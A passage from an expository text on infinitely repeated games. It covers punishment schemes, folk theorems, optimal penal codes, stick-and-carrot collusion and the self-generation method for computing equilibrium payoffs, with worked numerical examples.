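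Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, gave a formula for how long each punishment must last. Let L be a player's loss in each round of being punished, and R the most a player can gain in one round by deviating or by cutting short someone else's punishment. A player who deviates from the normal path is punished for slightly more than R/L rounds, and one who breaks off a punishment with m rounds left is punished for slightly more than m × R/L rounds. Each punishment can therefore be longer than the one it enforces, but all of them are finite, and without discounting a loss counts in full however late it comes.

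### Why escalation fails under discounting

With discounting, even an endless punishment has a limited present value. Fudenberg and Maskin constructed a game with two actions, here called helping and harming, in which Rubinstein's method fails for this reason.

| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 helps** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1 harms** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Helping is always the better action in a single round, and a player who always helps gets at least 0, so the minmax payoff is 0. If players can sustain any payoffs above their minmax, they should be able to sustain an average of 0.5 each. They could do this with a public lottery in which both help with probability 3/4 and both harm with probability 1/4. No one would want this outcome, since both would get 1 by always helping, but it tests whether threats can hold players below their stage-game equilibrium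 payoff.

When the lottery requires both to harm, a player who helps instead gains 1. The other player can punish this by harming, but then gets −2 a round, 2.5 below the normal average, while the punished player still gets 0, only 0.5 below it. The next table shows how many rounds each punishment must last if a player who fails to punish faces a longer punishment in turn.

| Punishment for | No discounting | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 |
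|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original deviation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Failing to carry out the first punishment | 17 | 18 | 32 | impossible |
| Failing to carry out the second | 87 | 187 | impossible | – |
| Failing to carry out the third | 437 | impossible | – | – |

At δ = 0.9, a player who punishes for three rounds and then returns to normal play averages about −0.18. The player could get at least 0 by always helping, so no threat, however long, would be enough to make them carry out the punishment. At δ = 0.95, the three-round punishment is credible if a 32-round punishment supports it, but a player who carried out those 32 rounds would average about −1.5. Each further level of punishment needs a higher discount factor than the one before. The required values approach 1, so at any fixed δ below 1, some level is not credible.

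### Restarting the punishment

Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players replaces the chain with a single punishment. After any deviation, the players hold each other to their minmax payoffs for a fixed number of rounds, T, and then return to the normal path. If either player deviates during the punishment, the T rounds start again.

Let v be a player's normal average payoff, m the payoff when both players impose the minmax on each other, and d the highest payoff from a single deviation. At the start of the punishment, a player can expect an average of

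w = (1 − δ^T)m + δ^T v.

The strategies are subgame-perfect if two conditions hold for each player.

1. Deviating from the normal path does not pay: v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δw.
2. Accepting the punishment is worth at least the minmax payoff. A player who deviates during the punishment gets at most the minmax payoff in that round, because the opponent is still imposing it, and then faces the whole punishment again. This is not worthwhile if w is at least as large as the minmax payoff. Later in the punishment, the return to normal is closer and deviating is even less attractive.

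The punishment must be long enough to satisfy the first condition and short enough to satisfy the second. If v is above the minmax for each player and δ is close enough to 1, some length satisfies both.

During the punishment in Aumann's game, Rowena divides greedily and Colin punishes, so both get 0. With δ = 0.93 and T = 20 rounds of punishment, each has a value of 10 × 0.93^20, or about 2.34, when the punishment starts. If Rowena is greedy on the normal path, she gets 0.07 × 100 + 0.93 × 2.34, or about 9.2, which is less than 10. If Colin acquiesces during the punishment, he gets 0.07 × 1 + 0.93 × 2.34, or about 2.25, which is less than 2.34. If Rowena divides evenly during the punishment, she still gets 0 and the count restarts, so she gains nothing. At this discount factor, any punishment of 16 to 31 rounds works. A shorter one would not deter Rowena, and with a longer one Colin would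 rather accept 1 in every round.

The same method works in the game of helping and harming. At δ = 0.9, where the chain of punishments failed at the second level, a single round in which both players harm each other is enough. This punishment gives each player an average payoff of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35, while a player who helps instead and then faces the punishment again averages 0.9 × 0.35, or about 0.32. Both players get −1 in the round of harm, so the punisher no longer suffers more than the victim.

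Players can need more patience to cooperate when their threats must be credible. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium of Aumann's game, Colin must expect an average of at least 1 after every history, since he can always secure that much. Giving Colin 1 and Rowena as little as possible requires mixing the even split with rounds in which both get nothing, so she must also expect at least 1. The most severe credible punishment therefore leaves her with 1, and dividing evenly in every round requires 10 ≥ 100(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 10/11. This is about 0.909, slightly above the 0.9 that the threat of eternal punishment requires. At δ = 0.91, a punishment of exactly 24 rounds works, and no other length does. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games*, later gave conditions under which the payoffs attainable in Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria are the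 same above some discount factor below 1.

Robustness to small changes in δ is easier to achieve here than with reactive strategies. If the conditions hold strictly, as they do at δ = 0.93, they still hold when δ changes slightly. Robustness is harder to achieve in games where players must randomise to hold an opponent to the minmax, because a player randomises willingly only if the actions are equally good, and the later rewards that make them so depend on δ. According to *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, equilibria that are robust to changes in the discount factor still support many payoffs when actions are observable, but fewer than the standard folk theorem allows.

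Rowena and Colin would both be better off if they agreed to skip the 20 rounds of punishment, but subgame perfection requires only that neither can gain by deviating alone. The construction is limited to two players, because three or more may have no combination of actions that holds all of them to their minmax payoffs at once. In larger groups, Fudenberg and Maskin instead reward the players who carry out the punishment.

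## Which payoffs patient players can sustain

Each punishment described so far supports one particular outcome. A folk theorem identifies every combination of average payoffs that sufficiently patient players can sustain in some equilibrium. To be a candidate, a combination must be one the players can produce, and it must give each player at least what they could secure alone.

### Feasible and individually rational payoffs

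A combination of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it with some mixture of the stage game's outcomes. With two players, each outcome is a point on a graph, with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis. The feasible set is the region inside a string pulled tight around these points. In the running example, it is the parallelogram with corners (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3).

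A combination is *individually rational* if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff, which is 1 in the running example. This condition cuts off the two tips of the parallelogram and leaves a kite with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5), half the original area. The efficient payoffs are on the two edges that meet at (2, 2). A lone defector gets 3 in a round, but no equilibrium gives player 1 an average above 2.5, because player 2 would then average less than 1.

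Together, the two conditions can keep a player's payoff above her minmax. In Aumann's game, as the previous section showed, Rowena gets at least 1 whenever Colin gets his minmax payoff of 1, although her own minmax is 0. The individually rational payoffs therefore form a triangle with corners (1, 1), (10, 10) and (100, 1), and no equilibrium gives Rowena an average below 1.

All this assumes that the players share a discount factor. Lehrer and Pauzner showed in 1999 that two players with different discount factors can do better by trading payoffs across time, with the more patient one accepting less early in return for more later (as explained in Kim and Morooka, 2023, *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*). Suppose player 1 has δ = 0.5 and player 2 has δ = 0.9 in the running example. If player 1 defects alone in round 0 and both cooperate from then on, player 1 averages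 2.5 and player 2 averages 1.8. With a common discount factor, player 2 could get at most 1 when player 1 gets 2.5.

### Mixing outcomes without a lottery

The split (2.25, 1.5), which the players reached earlier with a public lottery, is halfway along the efficient edge from (2, 2) to (2.5, 1). Both players cooperate three quarters of the time, and player 1 alone defects the rest of the time.

With the public lottery, both players see when player 1 may defect, so player 2 can recognize cheating. If player 1 used a private coin toss to decide when to defect, player 1 would rather defect every time, and player 2 could not tell cheating from a run of tosses that happened to call for defection.

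The players can also take turns, with three rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one in which player 1 defects alone. At δ = 0.9 the payoffs are 2.21 and 1.58, because the defection comes last in each cycle and is discounted more. If the defection comes first, the payoffs are 2.29 and 1.42. Both pairs of payoffs approach (2.25, 1.5) as δ approaches 1.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) thought that players without a lottery could only approximate some payoffs. *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) corrected this by showing that patient players can reach them exactly. The proof starts from a rule found by Sylvain Sorin, in which each outcome has a target weight and the players choose, in each round, the outcome with the most weight still to use up. The rule works if δ is at least 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of outcomes, so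 3/4 is enough for the four outcomes of the running example.

But a sequence with the right average may still not be an equilibrium. For (2.25, 1.5) at δ = 0.9, Sorin's rule prescribes mutual cooperation in rounds 0 to 6, then alternates lone defections by player 1 with mutual cooperation. From round 7 on, player 2 would average about 0.95. Player 2 can guarantee 1 by defecting forever, so no threatened punishment would keep player 2 cooperating.

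Fudenberg and Maskin solved this by building the sequence from short cycles, each with payoffs close to the target, so that the continuation payoffs also stay close to it. In the running example, it is enough to track s, the share of the remaining weight that player 1's lone defections still have to fill. It starts at 0.25, rises to s/0.9 after a round of mutual cooperation and falls to (s − 0.1)/0.9 after a lone defection. If player 1 defects alone whenever s is at least 0.3, the lone defections occur in rounds 2, 6, 10, 13 and so on, and the averages are exactly 2.25 and 1.5. Player 2's continuation payoff is 2 − 2s, which never falls below 1.33, so the grim trigger deters both players from deviating.

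The lottery still affects the set of equilibria as a whole. With a lottery, the set of subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and it never shrinks as δ rises. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) gives an example in which the set without a lottery is not convex at any discount factor.

### The main versions of the theorem

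The game of helping and harming from the previous section is a useful test of how much each version covers. In the stage-game equilibrium, both players help and each gets 1. The minmax payoff is 0. The test is whether two players can sustain an average of 0.5 each.

**Nash equilibrium.** Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs in a Nash equilibrium. They choose the actions that produce these payoffs until one player deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to the minmax forever. The condition on δ is the same as for the grim trigger, with the minmax as the payoff after a deviation. It holds for δ close enough to 1 because each player averages more than the minmax when no one deviates. In the test game, the players can sustain 0.5 each if δ is at least 2/3. But the threat is not credible, because a player who carried it out would get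 −2 in every round against an opponent who helps.

**Subgame perfection without discounting.** Aumann and Shapley proved that players who do not discount can sustain the same payoffs with credible threats, in a 1976 manuscript later published as *Long-Term Competition* (1994). These players care only about their long-run average payoff. Punishing someone for a finite number of rounds does not lower the punishers' average payoff, so they don't need to be threatened into doing it.

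Rubinstein's players, by contrast, compare running totals, so every round counts, and he needed the chain of ever longer punishments described earlier. The two criteria also differ at the edge of the individually rational set. In his 1979 paper, Rubinstein drew the set of sustainable payoffs under each criterion for the running example. Players who care about long-run averages can sustain (2.5, 1), but players who compare running totals cannot, because player 2 gains 1 by defecting and even the worst possible punishment, a payoff of 1 in every round, never offsets that gain.

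In Friedman's theorem, players respond to a deviation by reverting to a stage-game equilibrium. This threat is simple and credible, and the theorem allows for discounting, but it covers only payoffs above those of the equilibrium. In the running example, the equilibrium gives both players their minmax payoff, so the theorem covers everything above (1, 1). In the test game, it supports no further payoffs, since no outcome pays more than the 1 that both players get by helping.

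**Subgame perfection with discounting.** Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 theorem removes this restriction. For any feasible payoffs above the minmax in a two-player game, some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces them when the discount factor is close enough to 1. Their proof uses the mutual punishment that restarts after every deviation, which supports payoffs of 0.5 each in the test game at δ = 0.9. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition.

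The theorem also allows for punishers who randomise, which can lower the minmax. *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016) gives the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent who must choose a side outright can only hold this player to 1, because the player will match it, but an opponent who picks a side at random holds the player to an expected payoff of 0.

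### Three players with the same interests

Fudenberg and Maskin found a three-player game in which the folk theorem fails. Each player chooses A or B. Everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same letter and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different letters, so every player's minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives anyone an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

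1. In any round, at least two of the three players lean the same way, meaning that both choose A with probability at least 1/2 or both choose B with probability at least 1/2. The remaining player can choose that letter and get an expected payoff of at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. Let w be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. All three players always get the same payoff, so w is the same for everyone. In the first round of the equilibrium that pays w, some player can get at least 1/4 by deviating, as step 1 shows. Play after the deviation must again be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it pays at least w.
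3. The deviation therefore pays at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw. In equilibrium this cannot exceed w, so w ≥ 1/4.

If each player tosses a fair coin in every round, all three letters match with probability 2 × 1/8, so the players get exactly 1/4 on average. Tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so by Friedman's theorem patient players can sustain every average payoff between 1/4 and 1.

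Players who discount future payoffs cannot sustain an average of 0.1, for example. Suppose players 1 and 2 must punish player 3 by choosing A and B, and player 3 chooses A. Player 2 can end the punishment by switching to A, which gives everyone 1. The others cannot punish player 2 for this without punishing themselves, and they cannot reward player 2 for staying with B without also rewarding player 3. Players who do not discount can still sustain 0.1, because a gain in one round has no weight in their average. With even slight discounting, players cannot sustain any average below 1/4.

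The difficulty depends on the players giving any particular round the same weight as one another. Kim and Morooka study the same game with players who retire and are replaced at staggered dates. In any round the three players are at different stages of their careers, so they weight that round differently. Their average lifetime payoffs can therefore differ even though they get identical payoffs in every round.

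### Rewarding the punishers

With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin's proof relies on being able to treat players differently after a punishment. Let v(i) be player i's target payoff. For each player, choose a lower payoff v′(i) that is still above that player's minmax, and choose a small bonus ε. The players then follow these rules.

1. **Normal play.** Everyone chooses the actions that produce the target payoffs.
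2. **Punishment.** If player i deviates alone, the others hold player i to the minmax for T rounds.
3. **Aftermath.** From then on, player i averages v′(i), and every other player j averages v′(j) + ε.

If any player deviates alone during the punishment or the aftermath, the players begin a new punishment of that player. They ignore simultaneous deviations.

Suppose every player in a game gets 2 in normal play, has a minmax payoff of 0, gets −1 in each round of punishing someone else, and can get at most 4 in a round. Let v′ be 1, ε be 0.5 and T be 4. The table compares the average payoffs, at δ = 0.95, from following the rules and from deviating once.

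| Player's situation | Following the rules | Deviating once (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| Being punished, four rounds left | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Punishing someone else, four rounds left | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Aftermath, after being punished | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Aftermath, after punishing | 1.50 | 0.97 |

Without the bonus, even extremely patient punishers might refuse to punish. A punisher who keeps punishing loses 1 in each of four rounds and then gets 1, a total of −3 over five rounds. One who refuses might get 4 in the first round and 0 in the next four, a total of 4. Both would get 1 per round afterwards, so refusing could leave the punisher up to 7 better off. If the players hardly discount, the bonus of 0.5 a round makes up for this within 14 rounds, and any bonus after that is a net gain.

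The proof works only if the feasible set contains, for each player, an aftermath in which everyone else gets the bonus and that player does not. Fudenberg and Maskin ensured this by requiring *full dimensionality*, a feasible set with as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid. In the game with letters, the set is only a line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so nobody can get a bonus unless everyone does.

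Punishers will randomise between actions only if those actions are equally good for them. Fudenberg and Maskin ensured this by adjusting each punisher's later reward based on the actions that player took during the punishment.

### A weaker condition

Full dimensionality is stricter than necessary. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) replaces it with *non-equivalent utilities*, which requires that no player's payoffs can be turned into another's by shifting them and rescaling by a positive factor. Two players with equivalent payoffs rank every lottery over outcomes the same way, so punishing one always punishes the other.

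Suppose three players divide a total of 6 in every round and the target is 2 each. Their payoffs always add up to 6, so the feasible set lies in a plane and full dimensionality fails. Fudenberg and Maskin's construction also fails, because it requires payoffs v′ that are below the target for everyone. But the players can still move to payoffs of (1.8, 2.1, 2.1) after punishing player 1, (2.1, 1.8, 2.1) after punishing player 2, and (2.1, 2.1, 1.8) after punishing player 3. Each player then gets less after their own punishment than at the target or after anyone else's punishment. This is enough because only one player at a time needs to be deterred.

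To find such aftermaths in general, Abreu and colleagues took two feasible payoff combinations for each pair of players, chosen so that the pair rank them in opposite ways. With three players, this gives six combinations. For player i's aftermath, they mixed all six, with weights that decrease from player i's worst combination to their best. They used the same six weights for every player, assigned by that player's own ranking, so each player gets less from their own mixture than from any other player's.

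The condition is also necessary in games where no two players can be at their lowest individually rational payoffs at once. If a whole group can be at those payoffs together, its members can have identical payoffs without causing a problem. If the game with letters paid 1 only for three As, all three players could choose B, and nobody could get more than 0 by deviating alone. A public lottery that selects three As one time in ten and three Bs otherwise would then easily sustain an average of 0.1.

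Quan Wen later removed the need for conditions on the payoffs by raising the minmax to an *effective minmax*. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player when the best reply may come from that player or from anyone with equivalent payoffs. In the original game with letters, it is 1/4 if players can randomise.

### Many equilibria

The folk theorem shows that patient players can reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium, but not that they will. Every point in the running example's kite is an equilibrium payoff for patient players, including the interior points, which are all inefficient. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) similarly concludes that in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, the players' memory and discounting affect the outcome at least as much as the learning rule does.

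Efficient equilibria can also be very unequal. At (2.5, 1), player 2 cooperates in every round but averages no more than under permanent mutual defection, while player 1 gets the entire gain from cooperation.

Some equilibria of a repeated game leave everyone worse off than a single meeting would. Suppose δ = 1/2 in the game of helping and harming, and both players harm each other in round 0 and help from then on. Each averages 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 1 = 0, although both would get 1 by helping from the start. If any deviation in round 0 makes the players begin again, a player who helps in that round gets 0 and then faces the same plan, also worth 0. Neither gains by deviating, so this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

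The theorem also applies only to sufficiently patient players. For each payoff combination separately, it guarantees that some discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain it. Fudenberg and Maskin noted in 1990 that at any fixed discount factor below 1, some individually rational payoffs typically cannot be sustained.

The running example is an exception if the players have a public lottery, because they can sustain the whole kite once δ reaches 1/2. Permanent defection gives the corner (1, 1), and the grim trigger gives (2, 2). For (2.5, 1), player 1 defects alone in round 0, and the players then use a lottery that gives player 2 an average of 1/δ. As shown earlier, player 2 will follow such a lottery when δ is at least 1 divided by that average, and that condition holds with equality here. Player 2's average from round 0 is δ × 1/δ = 1, the same as from defecting. Swapping the roles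 gives (1, 2.5), and a single public draw before round 0 can produce any mixture of the four corners. The players can therefore sustain the split (2.25, 1.5) at δ = 1/2, whereas repeating the same lottery in every round required δ = 2/3.

Other games require far more patience, as Rowena and Colin's even split and the hundred-firm cartel showed. The folk theorem alone does not determine whether a punishment harsher than returning to the stage-game equilibrium would hold such a cartel together at a lower δ.

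## Harsher punishments for less patient players

Folk theorems describe what players can sustain as the discount factor δ approaches 1. In practice, two firms may have a discount factor well below 1. How much cooperation they can sustain then depends on how severe a punishment can be while remaining credible, because a player with more to lose needs less patience to resist the same temptation.

### One punishment for each player

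A strategy has to cover every history, so it could prescribe a different response to every offence. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that n players who discount the future need only n + 1 paths of play: the intended path and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a player deviates alone from the intended path or any punishment path, everybody switches to the start of that player's punishment path.

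Such a plan is subgame-perfect if, for every player at every point on every path,

(1 − δ) × gain from deviating now ≤ δ × (continuation payoff − payoff from the player's own punishment).

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, use a condition of this kind to look for collusion between pricing programs, because a program that punishes must act differently after a rival defects than after the rival cooperates.

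We need only n + 1 paths because, in any equilibrium, we can replace whatever follows a deviation by player j with the equilibrium that is worst for player j. This threat is at least as severe as the original, so player j still has no reason to deviate. The other players will carry it out because the replacement is itself an equilibrium. The argument requires that a worst equilibrium exists, and Debraj Ray's *Repeated Games* (2006) proves that it does under mild conditions. Abreu called the collection of worst equilibria, one per player, an *optimal penal code*.

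Small and large offences therefore bring the same punishment. Rubinstein's players, who did not discount, needed longer punishments for larger offences. With discounting, restarting the same punishment can be enough, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player construction.

Harsher punishments help only where the stage-game equilibrium pays more than the minmax. In the running example, permanent mutual defection already pays the minmax payoff of 1, so no punishment is harsher than the grim trigger, and cooperation still requires δ ≥ 1/2. The same is true of firms that sell identical goods and compete on price, because undercutting drives their stage-game profits to zero. Ray shows that n such firms can share the monopoly profit if δ is at least 1 − 1/n.

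Abreu gave an example with two firms that each choose a low, medium or high output.

| | Firm 2 low | Firm 2 medium | Firm 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm 1 medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **Firm 1 high** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms would like to produce low outputs and earn 10 each. In the only Nash equilibrium, both produce medium output and earn 7 each, but a firm facing high output can earn at most 0, so the minmax payoff is 0. The next table shows how patient the firms must be to keep their outputs low under different punishments for firm 1. Firm 2's punishments are the same with the roles reversed.

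| Punishment for firm 1 | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| Both produce medium forever | 5/8 (0.63) |
| Both produce high once, then both low | 3/5 (0.60) |
| Firm 1 medium and firm 2 high once, then firm 1 low and firm 2 medium forever | 4/7 (0.57) |
| Firm 1 low and firm 2 high forever | 8/15 (0.53) |
| Firm 1 medium and firm 2 high once, then both low | 5/14 (0.36) |

Ray lists the first four punishments as successive improvements and stops at the fourth, which holds firm 1 to exactly 0. Under that punishment, firm 2 earns 7 a round when it could earn 15, so its willingness to punish determines the threshold for δ. The fifth punishment is milder, leaving firm 1 with an average of 1 at δ = 5/14. But firm 2 gives up only 2 for one round and then returns to earning 10, so it is willing to punish at a much lower δ.

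No threat can sustain low outputs below δ = 1/3, because cheating once for 15 and then getting 0 forever would beat getting 10 every round. A public lottery reaches this limit. After the bad round in the fifth punishment, the firms return to low outputs with probability 4/5 and repeat the bad round with probability 1/5. At δ = 1/3, this gives firm 1 an average payoff of 0, and both firms are willing to carry out the punishment.

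### The stick and the carrot

*Stick-and-carrot* strategies punish with a bad round at first and then return to cooperation. MIT OpenCourseWare applies them to the Cournot market described earlier, where the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. With two firms, each earns 1/8 by colluding, 9/64 by cheating and 1/9 in the stage-game equilibrium, so the grim trigger sustains collusion only if δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

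Suppose instead that after any deviation each firm produces 1 in the next round, so the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. If both firms do produce 1, they go back to colluding in the following round. Otherwise, they repeat the punishment.

- **While they collude,** cheating gains 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64 now and costs 1/8 in the next round. It does not pay if δ/8 ≥ 1/64, or δ ≥ 1/8.
- **While they flood the market,** a firm cannot gain by cutting its output, because the rival's output alone keeps the price at zero. The firm would earn nothing now and postpone the return to collusion by a round, leaving it with an average of δ²/8 instead of δ/8.

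The discount factor needed for full collusion falls from 0.53 to 0.125 because one round at a price of zero reduces a cheating firm's profit by 1/8, nine times as much as one round of ordinary competition does. Even at δ = 0.05, where full collusion fails, the firms can sustain outputs of about 0.281 each and earn 0.123 each, close to the 0.125 they would earn under full collusion.

Because production is free, harsh punishment is unusually easy to sustain. If the rival's output already pushes the price to zero, a firm earns nothing whatever it does, so both firms flooding the market is a second Nash equilibrium of the stage game, with zero profits. The firms could threaten to play it forever after a deviation, which would lower the threshold discount factor to 1/9.

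When production is costly, the punishment must include a return to collusion, because a firm that floods the market makes a loss and would otherwise produce nothing. With a cost of 0.01 per unit and δ = 1/9, each firm can produce about 1.53 in the punishment round and lose about 0.015. The return to collusion exactly offsets this loss, so the punishment is worth 0 to each firm when it begins. No punishment can be harsher, since a firm could always shut down. The threshold therefore stays at 1/9.

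Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) shows that the pattern holds generally for firms with identical costs that all choose the same output after every history. The worst equilibrium of this kind consists of one terrible round, followed by the best collusion the firms can sustain. That collusion depends on the threat of the terrible round, so the two outputs have to be worked out together. Punishments that treat the firms differently can be harsher, but Abreu could not describe them as completely, as the passages quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010) show.

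Flooding the market helps larger cartels much less. The table compares three threats in the same market without costs.

| Firms | Permanent return to the usual equilibrium | One round at price zero | Price zero forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.75 | none below 1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.962 | none below 1 | 0.961 |

With ten firms, a firm that cheats gains about twice its share of the cartel profit, so losing one round's share cannot deter it, but a longer price war can. At δ = 0.7, six rounds at a price of zero hold a ten-firm cartel together, while a return to ordinary competition would not. With a hundred firms, even the harshest threat is barely more effective than a return to ordinary competition, which already leaves each firm with almost no profit.

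The method assumes that the players know which game they will be playing. *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments* (Carroll, 2021) describes a firm that can sell good products, cheap ones, or sabotaged ones that nobody values. In one version of the game, punishing the firm by returning to the stage-game equilibrium supports good quality only if δ is at least 2/3, while a round of sabotage followed by good quality requires only 1/3. In a second version, the lowest δ that supports good quality is 3/8. If either version may occur in any round, and the strategies must be optimal whichever does, δ must be at least 3/7. A firm with δ = 0.4 could therefore be trusted to sell good products in either game alone, but not when its customers are unsure which comes next.

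### Promises drawn from the same set

The worst equilibrium relies on threats and rewards that are also equilibria, so finding it looks circular. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti based a method of calculation on this circularity in papers published in 1986 and 1990.

Start with any set W of payoff pairs, and treat it as a stock of promises about the future. W *supports* a pair of payoffs v if there are actions for today and a promised continuation payoff w in W such that, for each player i,

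v(i) = (1 − δ) × today's payoff + δ w(i), and

v(i) ≥ (1 − δ) × best payoff from deviating today + δ × lowest payoff for player i in W.

If W supports all its own members, it is *self-generating*, and all its members are equilibrium payoffs. The players can keep each promise by taking today's actions and making another promise from the same set, and they can repeat this every period. Discounting shrinks the present value of the remaining promise towards zero. In the running example at δ = 0.6, the set containing just (1, 1) and (2, 2), the continuation payoffs of grim trigger, is self-generating. Mutual defection with a promise of (1, 1) gives (1, 1). Mutual cooperation with a promise of (2, 2) gives (2, 2), and the threat of (1, 1) deters defection because cooperating gives 2, while defecting gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8.

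One can find all the equilibrium payoffs by starting with a set that is certainly too large, such as all feasible payoffs, and keeping only the payoffs that can be supported by continuation payoffs in that set. Repeating this step with each smaller set produces sets that shrink towards the equilibrium payoffs.

In the running example at δ = 0.6, the first pass starts from the feasible parallelogram. It includes the pairs (3, 0) and (0, 3), so the lowest payoff either player can get there is 0. But a player who defects gets at least 1 today, and so at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 on average. The pass therefore removes every pair that gives either player less than 0.4. The corner (3, 0) moves to (2.8, 0.4), which the players reach if player 1 defects alone today and they then receive (2.67, 0.67). Player 2 is just willing to cooperate, because the promised 0.67 just offsets the 1 that defecting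 would gain today.

In the second pass, the worst available punishment is 0.4 instead of 0, so cooperation needs a larger reward. The table shows the two numbers at δ = 0.6 and δ = 0.4.

| Pass | Worst punishment (δ = 0.6) | Promise needed to cooperate (δ = 0.6) | Worst punishment (δ = 0.4) | Promise needed to cooperate (δ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
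| 3 | 0.64 | 1.31 | 0.84 | 2.34 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 2.50 |

At δ = 0.6, permanent cooperation is worth 2 to each player, which is always enough to sustain cooperation, and with a public lottery the sets shrink to the full kite-shaped set of feasible and individually rational payoffs. At δ = 0.4, joint cooperation drops out in the second pass because both players would have to expect 2.10, and their combined payoff is never more than 4. Outcomes in which only one player cooperates drop out a little later, leaving only (1, 1).

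Coleman and Sargent run the same procedure on a computer for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 9 and mutual defection 3, with δ = 0.75. The worst punishment is 2.71 after ten passes, 2.98 after twenty and 2.999 after thirty, approaching the mutual defection payoff of 3.

### The prisoner's dilemma at every discount factor

Stahl (1991), in *The Graph of Prisoners' Dilemma Supergame Payoffs as a Function of the Discount Factor*, studied how the set of equilibrium payoffs changes with δ when players can coordinate on a shared random signal. In the running example, the set changes only at δ = 1/2, where it jumps from (1, 1) to the entire kite.

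Other payoffs produce intermediate stages. Suppose a lone cooperator got −1 instead of 0. Joint cooperation would still require δ ≥ 1/2, but cooperating alone would lower a player's payoff by 2 in that round. The player would then need a continuation payoff of at least 1 + 2(1 − δ)/δ, and no individually rational outcome gives a player more than 2.33. So when δ is at least 1/2 but below 0.6, nobody cooperates alone, and players who do not randomise privately can sustain any equal payoffs between 1 and 2, but no unequal ones.

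Without a public lottery, the graph is much stranger. In *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2002) studied the highest payoff player 1 can get in an efficient equilibrium. Their game is the running example with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Their results, converted to the scale used here, are as follows.

| Discount factor | Player 1's highest efficient payoff |
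|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | no efficient equilibrium |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.707 (1/√2) | 2.5 |
| Between 0.707 and 0.75 | 2.5 at some values, less at others |
| 0.75 and above | 2.5 |

Player 1 does worse at δ = 0.7 than at δ = 0.5, even though both players are more patient. In an efficient equilibrium that favours player 1, player 2 cooperates in every round, and will do so only if the continuation payoff is at least 1/δ. A round of being exploited, followed by mutual cooperation forever, is worth 2δ to player 2. Player 1 can therefore defect alone after round 0 only if 2δ ≥ 1/δ, or δ ≥ 0.707, because player 2 must be willing to cooperate in the round before. Below this value player 1 can defect alone only in round 0, and earns an average of 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ. This falls as δ rises because the first round counts for less. At 0.707 player 2 will accept a second exploited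 round, and player 1's payoff jumps back to 2.5, its value at δ = 0.5.

Player 1 can reach 2.5 at uncountably many discount factors between 0.707 and 0.75, but each of these has others arbitrarily close to it at which player 1 cannot. At those other values, the best efficient path eventually enters a repeating cycle. At 0.75 and above, the players can sustain every efficient split in the kite.

*On Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1986) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. When the discount factor δ is below 1/4, the only equilibrium payoff is 1 each. At the critical value, δ = 1/4, the equilibrium payoffs fill a two-dimensional region but do not include all the feasible and individually rational payoffs. *Critical Discount Factor Values in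 Discounted Supergames* (Berg and Kärki, 2018) finds the smallest δ at which they do, for all symmetric games with two players and two actions.

### Computing the equilibria

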